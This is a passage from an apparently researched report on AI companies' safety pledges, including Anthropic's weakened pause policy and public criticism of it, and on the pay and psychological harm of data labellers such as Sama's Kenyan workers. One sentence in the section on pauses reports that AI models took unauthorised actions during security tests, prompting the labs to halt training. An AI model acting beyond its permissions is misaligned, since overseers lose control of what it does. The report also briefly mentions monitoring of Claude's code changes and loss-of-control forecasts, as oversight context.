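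In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. *TIME* reported that under the new policy the company would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan's objection to pausing alone is serious, because a pause by one of several equally advanced labs might delay dangerous AI by only a few months.

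The argument also counts against having made the promise in the first place. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the promise would matter most if they pressed ahead. The new condition is much easier to avoid, because in a close race a company can nearly always say that somebody else is leading. Anthropic's policy still describes when the company would slow down, but the decision now depends far more on its own judgement of its competitors.

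Some critics had a low opinion of the policy even before the change. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that from the start Anthropic focused on future catastrophes and paid too little attention to present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and, more recently, to steal data from the Mexican government. On this view, the promise Anthropic weakened had never covered many of the harms that occur. This criticism of the policy's scope is fair, though a company can deal with fraud under other rules.

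Anthropic's record since then is mixed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic at first kept its strongest model back because of safety concerns, but it brought out a version of that model only four days before it applied to list its shares. The timing looks bad, but whether the release was reckless depends on how that version differed from the withheld one and what safeguards Anthropic had since added.

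### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement alleges that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that the company uses its safety image to win over investors, employees and the public but has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

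The signatories disagree about almost everything else in AI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) counts among them safety researchers, ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Lawrence Lessig, who had advised the Right to Warn group, all signed. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

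The signatories are varied enough that the statement is unlikely to have come from a single group with a grudge. But winning a Nobel Prize in physics doesn't give someone special knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards, and some signatories run their own technology companies, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now leads River AI.

The charge about self-improving AI is the easiest to support. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic warns of the danger while presenting the same work to investors as a core advantage, and anyone can check this against the documents for the share sale. The charge that Anthropic quietly weakened its pledges is right in substance, but "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic published the new policy and one of its founders explained the change to the press.

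The lobbying charge means different things to different signatories. The complaint in the statement is about "self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist could take to mean rules that burden smaller competitors. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety, in its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, alleges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthropic could in theory have done both, but people who think regulation goes too far would want the opposite remedy from those who think it does not go far enough.

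The record on two California bills is more favourable to Anthropic than the announcement suggests. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 that reduced the state's power to act before harm occurred, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and former employees Kokotajlo and William Saunders told its sponsor that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which was less strict.

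Amodei gave the opposite account the next day. Before ringing the opening bell at the Nasdaq, he said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). This does not answer the charge about pausing, since a company can be obsessed with safety and still decide that it cannot pause. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who would lose money in a long pause.

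### Pauses, risk reports and calls for regulation

Nevertheless, Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models during security tests in 2026. These steps are better evidence of commitment than statements, because idle chips are expensive and competitors can gain ground during a pause.

These steps were limited, however. OpenAI's halt lasted only two weeks, and both companies acted after something had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's original policy was supposed to stop training before a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Preventing a loss of control could require a lab to pause because of a forecast, and a lab that pauses after an accident may still be unwilling to do that.

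Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. They concede that when such a model goes wrong, the consequences can be worse. For example, a model that goes wrong half as often but does ten times as much damage each time causes five times as much harm overall.

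Published safety reports give outsiders more specific claims to examine. In a report of more than 100 pages, Anthropic assesses how much catastrophic risk its own systems pose. The report describes how the company monitors its staff's use of Claude for programming, checks the code changes Claude proposes, and protects its models from theft. Anthropic is judging its own work, and it redacted one appendix. But publishing a detailed claim about monitoring is riskier for the company than publishing a general assurance, because the detailed claim can turn out to be false.

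Calls for binding rules, such as Amodei's appeal for a slowdown, are harder to judge. They are consistent with Kaplan's reason for dropping the pledge, because a law would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone. But like the July staff letter, they require nothing of the companies until governments act. A lab's lobbying on an actual bill is therefore a better test, because its executives can then see what compliance would cost.

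### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the nearest thing to a regular outside assessment. For its 2025 editions, the institute collected evidence from public documents and from a questionnaire it sent to the companies. A panel of independent experts graded each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The overall grade is the average of the six, so good work on current harms can offset a poor plan for controlling superintelligence.

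In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic scored a C+ overall, just ahead of OpenAI. Both companies received a D+ for existential safety, the area closest to Superalignment's purpose. A year earlier, no company had scored above a D in that area. This is a slight improvement at best, and because the panel is small, it could as easily come from a change of reviewers or questions as from better planning.

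The grades favour companies that publish a lot. One of the six areas directly rewards openness, and in the others reviewers can give little credit for work that a lab keeps secret. A company may therefore score too low if its good safeguards are private, or too high if its staff ignore its well-written policies. Reviewers working from documents would have struggled to discover that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips, because the only written evidence until staff talked to reporters was the company's public pledge.

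Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, both signed the November statement against Anthropic. The index ranks Anthropic above OpenAI, while the statement says Anthropic is not safe, and both can be right if the whole industry falls short. The signatures make it hard to dismiss the C+ as a favour to Anthropic, but the company could reasonably ask whether people who have campaigned against it should oversee its next grade.

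## OpenAI's contracts with Sama in Kenya

OpenAI began paying for safety work in Nairobi in November 2021, twenty months before it promised computing power to its Superalignment team. It sent violent, hateful and sexual text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm whose Kenyan employees sorted the passages into categories. OpenAI used their labels to train a toxicity classifier, which it later built into ChatGPT as a filter.

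Perrigo (2023) made the arrangement public on 18 January 2023 in an investigation for *TIME*. He had reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. They spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. The documents are good evidence of the contract terms and basic pay. The descriptions of daily work came from a few of the about three dozen workers, but others have since given similar accounts under their own names. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's employees had contributed to the filter.

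### What the workers labelled

Sama divided the workers into three teams, for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They labelled passages for a classifier and did no preference ranking. TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, an interview with two of the workers, therefore mistakenly calls the work RLHF.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., August 2022) describes how OpenAI trained such a filter. It mentions "external annotators" without naming Sama, and some of the methods it describes may date from after Sama's work ended. Steven Adler, the safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, co-wrote the paper. The filter estimated whether a text belonged to any of eight categories. Five were broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and three covered the most severe cases, such as sexual content involving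 children.

The worst material is rare in ordinary use. Only 0.017 per cent of the prompts the researchers sampled contained hateful threats, so labelling prompts at random would turn up about one in every 5,900. The researchers therefore used earlier versions of the filter to pick out passages that were likely to break the rules, which produced as many as 22 times more examples. Where examples were still too few, they used GPT-3 to write some, including forum posts about teenagers harming themselves. This made the labelling much more efficient, but disturbing text made up a far higher proportion of what labellers read than of what OpenAI's customers wrote.

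Few of the workers had signed up for this work. According to The Wall Street Journal's podcast *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), team leader Bill Mulinya's group had previously labelled cars and trees in pictures of streets. Another team leader, Richard Mathenge, came from a self-driving car project. At first Mulinya and his colleague Alex Kairu did not know that their client was OpenAI, or where the texts came from.

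### Pay and workload

Perrigo and the two companies gave different figures for much of the arrangement.

| Subject | Perrigo's documents and interviews | The companies' account |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 (Sama) |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 (Sama) |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time (Sama) |
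| Contract value | About $200,000 | About $150,000 (OpenAI) |

The two contract values are compatible. The higher one is the total of three contracts that OpenAI signed in late 2021. Both companies said that OpenAI did not pay the full amount because the work ended early.

The two sides are also closer on pay than their ranges suggest. Most of the workers were "agents", the most junior labellers, with a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month and a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. Perrigo calculated that this came to at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or $1.44 for an agent who met every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, could earn up to $2. Sama's lowest figure is 14 cents above Perrigo's. The company would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74, so the top of its range may reflect the pay of a few senior people rather than that of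 the typical labeller.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work. CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* also reports this rate, based on documents. Workers took home between 11 per cent ($1.32) and 16 per cent ($2) of that fee according to Perrigo's figures, or between 12 and 30 per cent according to Sama's.

Sama replied that the fee covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders. Some of the money not paid to junior staff therefore went to other people on the project, and some went in tax. An employer with these overheads has to charge more than it pays its junior staff, but how much more was reasonable depends on what Sama spent on each item and kept as profit, which would be in its accounts.

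The hourly comparison may also be misleading, because OpenAI's total payment looks too small for the size of the team. At $12.50 an hour, $150,000 buys 12,000 hours, or a little over seven weeks of full-time work for 36 people, but the project lasted about four months. The teams may have been smaller for part of that time or had other work, in which case the percentages above would still hold. But if Sama billed OpenAI for only some of the hours its employees worked, the employees' share was larger. Thirty-six people earning $240 a month for four months would have received about $35,000, or 23 per cent of what OpenAI paid.

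The lowest pay in either range was below the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was then $1.52 an hour. An agent on $1.32 earned 13 per cent less than that, and one on Sama's figure of $1.46 earned 4 per cent less. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so the comparison does not prove that Sama broke the law. The real gap is probably smaller, because the labellers' figures are after tax and a minimum wage is normally stated before tax.

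Mathenge told TheWrap that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour, and sometimes less. This is lower than anyone else's figure, but he may have meant basic pay, which works out at about 93 cents an hour for an agent without the bonus.

Sama told The Wall Street Journal that it set pay by a recognised formula for a living wage. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford University project that scores companies on working conditions, later examined Sama's method and found that it left workers' dependants out of the cost of food. Food is usually the largest expense for a poor household, so this omission lowers the resulting wage figure considerably. However, Fairwork assessed 2025 wages, and Sama may have used a different calculation four years earlier.

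The dispute over workload is harder to resolve. A worker who read 70 passages in a nine-hour shift would have nearly eight minutes for each, while one who read 250 would have just over two. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, so anyone who read 250 in a day must have had mostly short ones. Both figures could be right for different months, because the first passages were at most two sentences long and later ones were five or six paragraphs.

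A rough calculation supports Sama's figure. At the contract rate, $150,000 would buy 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts. The workers would have labelled about 93,000 passages at 70 a shift, or 200,000 at 150. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands", which is closer to the first total. But the calculation assumes that one person read each passage. If several people labelled the same text, or quality analysts reread much of it, the workers' figures become plausible again. In *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, a *Guardian* report by Rowe (2023), the quality analyst Mophat Okinyi gave a still higher figure of up to 700 passages a day.

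### Counselling and the workers' accounts of harm

All four of Perrigo's sources said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse he had read. He said he read similar passages all week, and that by Friday picturing them had left him disturbed.

The workers who later gave their names described similar effects. Okinyi had insomnia, anxiety and panic attacks, and began to avoid people after reading about rapists. He found it hard to be near his young stepdaughter because she reminded him of the texts. His pregnant wife told him he had changed, and she left him. Kairu had nightmares and asked his brother to stay with him before he went to sleep. Mathenge, a team leader, saw his staff become withdrawn and reluctant to come to work.

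Perrigo took some time to understand how text could do this. In CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), he said he was used to interviewing Facebook moderators, who watched violent videos. One of his sources explained that the effect of the text built up over weeks and months until it was impossible to get rid of.

These accounts are credible evidence that the work harmed some people badly, but they do not show how many. The workers who spoke to reporters chose to do so, and colleagues who coped well had less reason to speak. The interviews also cannot separate the effects of the texts from those of the pandemic or money worries. Some widely reported testimony is about a different job. Naftali Wambalo, whom CBS News interviewed for a report on Sama's work for both Meta and OpenAI, described watching killings and abuse in material from social media, so his testimony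 is not evidence of harm from OpenAI's text project.

Sama and the workers agree that it offered counselling but disagree about access and quality. Workers told Perrigo that sessions were rare because of pressure to be productive, and one said that managers repeatedly refused requests for individual appointments. Okinyi described sessions of 30 minutes to an hour in which the counsellor asked how his day had been. Mathenge thought the counsellor was unqualified. Sama says its therapists were licensed and available around the clock, and that its medical benefits covered psychiatrists. Appointment records could settle how often workers attended and whether managers turned them away. The quality of the counselling would be harder to establish, because a licensed therapist can still be poor at treating this kind of distress.

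Sama's leaders also said they had not known about the project's psychological impact. Mathenge told Rowe that he had tried to explain his team's condition to the company's wellness department and found it "very non-committal". If he is right, someone at Sama knew about the impact even if its leaders did not.

Several of the workers are still proud of what they did. Okinyi compared himself to a soldier who takes bullets for other people. He told TheWrap that he felt good about ChatGPT's success, but that "making it safe destroyed my family". The filter helped make ChatGPT safer than earlier chatbots, some of which had produced racist abuse within days of their release, but it worked best in English. Karen Hao, the *Journal*'s reporter, said in 2023 that Kairu would be more likely to see harmful text if he used ChatGPT in Swahili, his own language.

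### The image pilot and the early cancellation

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. The project appears to have been unrelated to ChatGPT. According to a billing document that Perrigo saw, Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images and OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. Some carried OpenAI's internal label for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess in the United States.

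Sama said its agreement with OpenAI had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to some illegal categories only after the work had begun. By Sama's account, its East African staff objected at once. The company then ended the pilot, gave notice that it would end all its other work for OpenAI, and dismissed the employees who had failed to vet the request.

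OpenAI said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. It first confirmed that it had received such images, but later said it had not opened the files and so could not confirm what they contained. Its first statement may have just repeated Sama's labels. The additional instructions would show whether OpenAI asked for illegal images or Sama misunderstood a list of categories.

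The timing suggests that press coverage of Sama's work for Facebook was another reason for the cancellation. On 14 February *TIME* published an investigation by Perrigo into Sama's content moderation for Facebook, in which employees watched videos of executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Four employees said their managers had attributed the decision to the Facebook article. The image pilot took place in the same month, so both reasons could be true.

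Sama gave Rowe a third explanation in 2023, saying it wanted to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision. This fits the events of early 2022 less well, because Sama kept moderating content for Facebook and did not announce its withdrawal from that work until January 2023. Sama says it spent the intervening year moving clients elsewhere. The Facebook contract was worth $3.9 million, about twenty times as much as OpenAI's, so dropping it would have cost Sama much more.

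Human resources staff told the labellers in late February that the company did not want to expose them to such content again. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one of them recalled. Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. Some of the workers lost their jobs. Most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, which had made up nearly 30 per cent of an agent's monthly pay.

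Mathenge said the cancellation left workers without an income while they were dealing with serious trauma. Sama replied that it had given full notice and offered everyone another project. It offered Kairu work labelling pictures of cars, but his mental health was getting worse and he wished someone had asked how he was. Ending the project stopped further exposure to the texts but did nothing to treat the people already harmed by them.

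Mathenge, Okinyi and Mulinya later helped organise other data workers. TIME reported that Mathenge was one of 150 African AI workers who voted in May 2023 to form a union of content moderators, and that he and three former colleagues petitioned Kenya's parliament that July. In the 2024 documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge traces the union to conditions at Sama.

### Who was responsible for what

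OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI itself had set no productivity targets. Workers' complaints to CBS News partly support the second claim. They said Sama made them finish assignments faster than its clients required, which Sama denies.

But OpenAI decided what the workers would read. Its researchers reviewed the texts before sending them to Sama, so they knew how disturbing the material was. They also chose the categories and dealt with difficult cases. Perrigo describes a document in which a Sama employee asked them how to label a story that was ambiguous about consent. The harm that workers describe came from the content, which OpenAI controlled, together with the number of passages and the quality of the counselling, which Sama controlled.

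OpenAI could also have used the contracts to protect the workers. It told Perrigo it had understood that Sama offered individual counselling, limited exposure to explicit content and let people refuse any task without penalty. OpenAI therefore recognised which protections the work required, but it did not say that it had checked whether Sama provided them.

Markov and colleagues put much more effort into the quality of the labels than into checking whether labellers had seen a counsellor. They held regular sessions with annotators on ambiguous cases. For each category, they audited ten passages that annotators had marked as undesirable and ten that the filter rated as probably undesirable, and they retrained annotators where the results were poor. Asking a sample of labellers about counselling would have taken less work than any of these steps.

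An OpenAI spokesperson told TheWrap that the company had asked Sama for more information about working conditions, and that Sama then said it was leaving content moderation. The spokesperson did not say when OpenAI asked. The answers could still have helped the workers on OpenAI's project if it asked before March 2022, but those workers had left the project long before *TIME*'s article appeared.

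OpenAI told TheWrap it had believed that its Sama contractors were getting $12.50 an hour, and told the *Journal* it had not known that they received only a small fraction. As an employer itself, OpenAI should have expected Sama to keep part of the fee, and it could have asked how much. If OpenAI really did not know, it did not deliberately choose wages below $2 an hour, but it was still careless about people doing essential safety work.

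Higher wages would have cost OpenAI very little. If the labellers earned about $35,000 between them, doubling their pay would have cost another $35,000. When Perrigo's article appeared, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a $10 billion investment from Microsoft. The low wages are therefore hard to excuse on grounds of cost, though OpenAI would have had to make sure that Sama passed the extra money on.

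OpenAI said it had chosen Sama partly for its "commitment to good practices". Sama marketed itself as an ethical company and claimed to have lifted more than 50,000 people out of poverty. When Fairwork first assessed it in 2023, after the content moderation had ended, Sama scored zero out of ten. Its score rose to five after it promised changes, then fell to three in 2025, when Fairwork could not confirm that it had kept seven of its 24 promises. Fairwork withholds a point whenever the evidence is insufficient, so a low score does not prove that conditions were bad in every area. Sama's scores still suggest that its reputation could not be relied on without checking.

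Perrigo thinks OpenAI was right to build the filter but regrets how Sama handled the work. OpenAI's payment for the labels is evidence that it took harmful output seriously a year before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI took less care over the harm to the people who produced the labels. It is unclear from this case whether this was usual for OpenAI, because Perrigo knew of no other outsourcing firm that had done this work for ChatGPT.

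In November 2026 Sama told its creditors that it was closing and selling its assets (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Sama, which OpenAI held responsible for the labellers' pay and care, may soon cease to exist, and its payroll and counselling records may become harder to obtain.

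## Surveys and interviews with data workers

Sama's work for OpenAI involved about three dozen people in one city. Surveys of data workers elsewhere suggest that the Sama workers' low pay and insecure jobs were fairly typical. The surveys are less informative about psychological harm, because most of the evidence on it comes from content moderators rather than people who rank a chatbot's answers.

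### What labs have disclosed about their raters

OpenAI sent its InstructGPT contractors an anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Of the respondents, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90 per cent had a degree. Fifty-three per cent described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, which Chalkidis misreports as the share of contractors based in Southeast Asia.

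The respondents generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay fair, though some found it repetitive. About half the contractors did not reply, and those who did were answering their client, so the results may be too positive. Still, they were plausibly happier than Sama's labellers, because they mostly read everyday requests and could ask the researchers questions.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) recruited Americans through Upwork and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They selected a group of about 30 and aimed to pay well above California's minimum wage. According to Chalkidis, 68 per cent of the workers were white and more than 70 per cent had a degree. Anthropic mostly let them use their own common sense about what counted as helpful or harmless, so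 a small and fairly uniform group had considerable influence over the model.

To collect data on harmlessness, Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model into giving harmful answers and then pick the more harmful of two. Preference ranking can therefore expose people to disturbing text, though these workers wrote the prompts themselves.

The labs have since disclosed much less. Chalkidis, whose review runs to September 2025, found nothing further about raters in OpenAI's documentation from GPT-4 onwards. Anthropic wrote in its reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it used several data work platforms, which were "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". Google wrote that its data collection met its own best practices, which it based on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Outsiders cannot tell from these documents how much raters earn.

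### Whom the studies reached

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) identifies 17 firms in the industry, using company websites and workers' knowledge. Ten of them have active operations in Africa and together cover 43 of its 55 countries. The map is good evidence that the industry is widespread, but not of its size. It lists one firm, Africashore, as having more than three million employees, which is hardly plausible. Many of the firms also run call centres, so some of their offices may do little work on AI.

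The same team surveyed 81 workers through the African Content Moderators Union. Five of the union's leaders are coauthors, including Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi, who worked on Sama's project for OpenAI. The survey is much narrower than the map. All but three respondents were content moderators, and 62 of the 66 who gave a location were in Kenya. Of the 68 who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama, so the survey cannot show whether Sama was typical of African firms.

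In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who find small tasks on online platforms, and between 600 and 700 answered most of the questions. Tubaro and colleagues collected 908 questionnaires from a French platform, 294 from workers in Madagascar and 2,428 from Spanish and Latin American users of two international platforms. They warn that their data collection methods differed too much from place to place for a strict comparison between countries.

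The nonprofit TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. They also interviewed 15 of those surveyed.

| Study | Respondents | Pay | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pidoux and colleagues | 81 people, nearly all content moderators in Kenya | Most earned $251 to $500 a month | A union distributed the questionnaire |
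| Raymond and colleagues | About 700 platform workers in Egypt | Average of $1.22 an hour, or $59 a month | Some tasks, such as liking videos, have little to do with AI |
| Tubaro and colleagues | 3,630 workers in France, Madagascar, Spain and Latin America | Lowest in Venezuela | Fieldwork ended in 2022 |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 workers in the United States | Median of $15 an hour | Recruited through a union, worker networks and social media |

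Recruiting through worker groups probably exaggerates how many data workers are unhappy. TechEquity and AWU-CWA wrote in their invitation to the American survey, the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that they wanted to help worker organisations "build worker power". Workers content with their jobs had less reason to spend ten minutes on the survey. In the African survey, 83 per cent of respondents were unemployed, and people who have lost a job tend to judge it more harshly than those who still have it.

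The way workers are recruited should bias some answers more than others. An angry worker may overstate how stressful a job was but still knows how long the contract lasted. Surveys may also understate some problems, because current employees who fear dismissal are likely to avoid a union's questionnaire. Nobody can correct for these biases, because there is no official list of data workers to compare a sample with. Pidoux and colleagues call their survey exploratory and do not claim that it is representative.

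### Pay and unpaid time

The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) said in a press release that the poor conditions seen in poorer countries "are also widespread in data work in the U.S." That may be true of insecurity, but not of hourly pay in dollars. The American median of $15 an hour is about twelve times the Egyptian average.

The Egyptian rate is not low by local standards, since the average worker in Egypt earns about $1.01 an hour. But platform workers averaged only 12 hours a week, which left them with 40 per cent of the monthly minimum wage. Nearly half had another job, but three quarters depended on the platforms to pay their bills. Income in the previous month ranged from less than $30 for nearly half of the workers to more than $300 for 4 per cent.

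Raymond and colleagues describe hourly rates as frozen since 2018, when the International Labour Organization put the average at $4.43. Their figure for Egypt is almost three quarters lower. The 2018 average comes from a survey of 75 countries, so the two figures are not directly comparable and it is unclear whether Egyptian rates have risen or fallen.

American workers also had too few paid hours, with a median of 29 a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent were paid for that time. A person who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another three unpaid makes about $13.60 an hour overall, or about $11.75 with eight hours of unpaid waiting. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

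In the African survey, 47 of the 58 people who answered the question about pay (81 per cent) earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. Pidoux and colleagues give 72 per cent, but they seem to have left out the five people in the lowest bracket. Sama's junior labellers on the OpenAI project earned about $240 a month, which would have put them in the bottom quarter of this group. The comparison is rough because the answers cover different years, but it suggests that these labellers were badly paid even for data workers in Nairobi.

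The lowest rates appear in Venezuela, where the currency had collapsed and people wanted dollars. Tubaro and colleagues found workers there solving captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. Office workers in Madagascar earned about as much as other outsourcing staff and had steadier incomes than platform workers, but inflation was eroding their wages.

Workers can also have trouble collecting their pay. One Egyptian worker said that a platform held payments for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and that there was another wait after that. Others used unofficial brokers in the United Arab Emirates.

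### Contracts and secrecy

Of the 63 people in the African survey who described their contract status, 24 per cent had contracts of less than three months, 22 per cent had contracts of more than a year, and 11 per cent had no contract. Sama accounted for 14 of the 15 contracts of less than three months and 18 of the 20 that the employer had renewed three or more times. Very short contracts therefore look more like Sama's practice than an industry norm. Such contracts let a firm get rid of a worker within weeks without dismissing them.

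Workers elsewhere face other kinds of insecurity. The American respondents had typically been with their employer for a year, and about a fifth were independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or overtime. In Madagascar, workers had employment contracts, but many were short because foreign demand fluctuated. An employment contract also gives limited protection when the employer is a small firm that could lose its main client.

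Two thirds of the African respondents complained of strict confidentiality agreements, and 83 per cent feared reprisals if they spoke up. The 83 per cent figure may be high because the union's leaders believe they lost their own jobs for speaking out, and their contacts know this. Secrecy is also common among the clients. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research group SOMO, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Silva found from public sources that these three companies, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 such services between them.

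Data workers have no valuable shares and can seldom pay for a lawyer, so they are less able than OpenAI's former staff to risk speaking out. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they are treated well, as was the former staff's silence until 2024.

### Psychological strain

Of the African respondents, 86 per cent reported problems with high emotional stress and 75 per cent reported a lack of psychological support. One moderator described nine-hour days with breaks of no more than five minutes. These answers fit the accounts of Sama's labellers, but nearly all come from people who moderated social media, often including videos. They are poor evidence about people who only label text, because the survey reached at most three of them.

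Silva also cites the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers investigate and write about their own workplaces, as evidence of low pay, insecurity and exposure to harmful content. Workers can describe a job in more detail than a questionnaire allows and decide which problems matter. However, the contributors are volunteers who want to report something, so their accounts cannot show how common the problems are.

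Money worries are the most prominent strain in Egypt and the United States. Nearly nine in ten American respondents worried at least sometimes about meeting their financial commitments. Many still wanted to keep their jobs. A third had a disability, and some said flexible work from home was the only kind they could do.

### Vendors' safeguards and Fairwork's ratings

Vendors describe much better conditions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public preference dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, relays claims from two of them. Scale AI says it sets pay by the skills required and the local cost of living, and offers support at all hours and an anonymous hotline. Translated, which supplied raters for languages other than English, says its active workers earn at least their local minimum wage. It also says it limits new sign-ups and matches people with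 tasks to reduce the unpaid time they spend looking for work.

Translated's measures address a complaint from workers in the American survey, while Scale AI's mostly help people after something has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues do not describe any check on either company's claims. They protected the raters by removing unsafe prompts and answers before the ranking began, but they did this partly by hand, so somebody still had to read unsafe material.

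Fairwork, the project that scored Sama, has assessed four of the 30 vendors on Silva's list, using interviews with workers and managers, surveys and documents. All four scored below five out of ten, so Sama's latest score of three is not unusual. Two of the four guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected workers' freedom to organise.

Appen, another large vendor, told Silva that it had since introduced rates at or above the local minimum wage and offered wellness services to people on sensitive projects. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas" and said its own safeguards kept earnings at or above the minimum wage. In 2025, however, workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI said they earned less than the legal minimum.

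Both could be right if they count hours differently. Scale AI pays by the task, so a worker's hourly earnings depend on whether the hours include unpaid waiting, training and rejected work. The company's logs of when workers were online would help settle the matter.

### Worker associations

Data workers have begun to organise. Kenya now has a Data Labelers Association as well as the union for content moderators. The association could also help researchers reach people who only label data, because the moderators' union reached almost none of them. Some Kenyan workers have also gone to court.

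Organising is harder for people who work alone at home. One Egyptian started a Facebook group for workers on a Microsoft platform and now has about 20 groups. Another said that people who complained together about a cut in rates were banned from the platform. In the United States, the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic fired people working on Google's Gemini after they raised concerns about pay and conditions, according to media reports that Silva cites.

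The gains from a successful campaign may not last. American raters who worked on Google's AI through Appen won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, with the support of the Alphabet Workers Union. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen, which depended on Google for roughly 30 per cent of its revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and the timing does not prove that the rise was the reason. But the raters could bargain only with Appen, which Google could replace.

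### Expert raters and AI feedback

As models improve, an ordinary reader can no longer tell which of two answers about chemistry or code is better. For the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, vendors therefore required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for software questions, and fluency in the language for questions in other languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries took part.

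Most of this work was done outside the countries known for low-paid labelling. About 85 per cent of the raters of general questions were in the United States, Britain or Canada, and the share was almost the same for science. Coding raters were more widely spread, with 20 per cent in India and 15 per cent in Egypt. Kenyans appear only among the raters for other languages, where they made up 0.6 per cent.

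Graduates in rich countries and programmers in poorer ones are therefore likely to benefit from the move to experts. Wang and colleagues do not report what the raters earned, though Scale AI says its pay takes expertise into account. The project was not a steady job either. Nvidia kept three judgements on each of about 40,000 comparisons, or about 19 per person. Including the judgements it discarded would raise that figure, but hardly enough for raters to make a living from the project.

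Labs also save money by replacing human judgements with those of AI models. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said this method steers the model by "explicit values" from a written constitution instead of values implied by raters' choices. AI feedback spares people from reading the worst material, but it also takes away the income from that work. When Sama withdrew from its work for OpenAI, its labellers objected to losing income.

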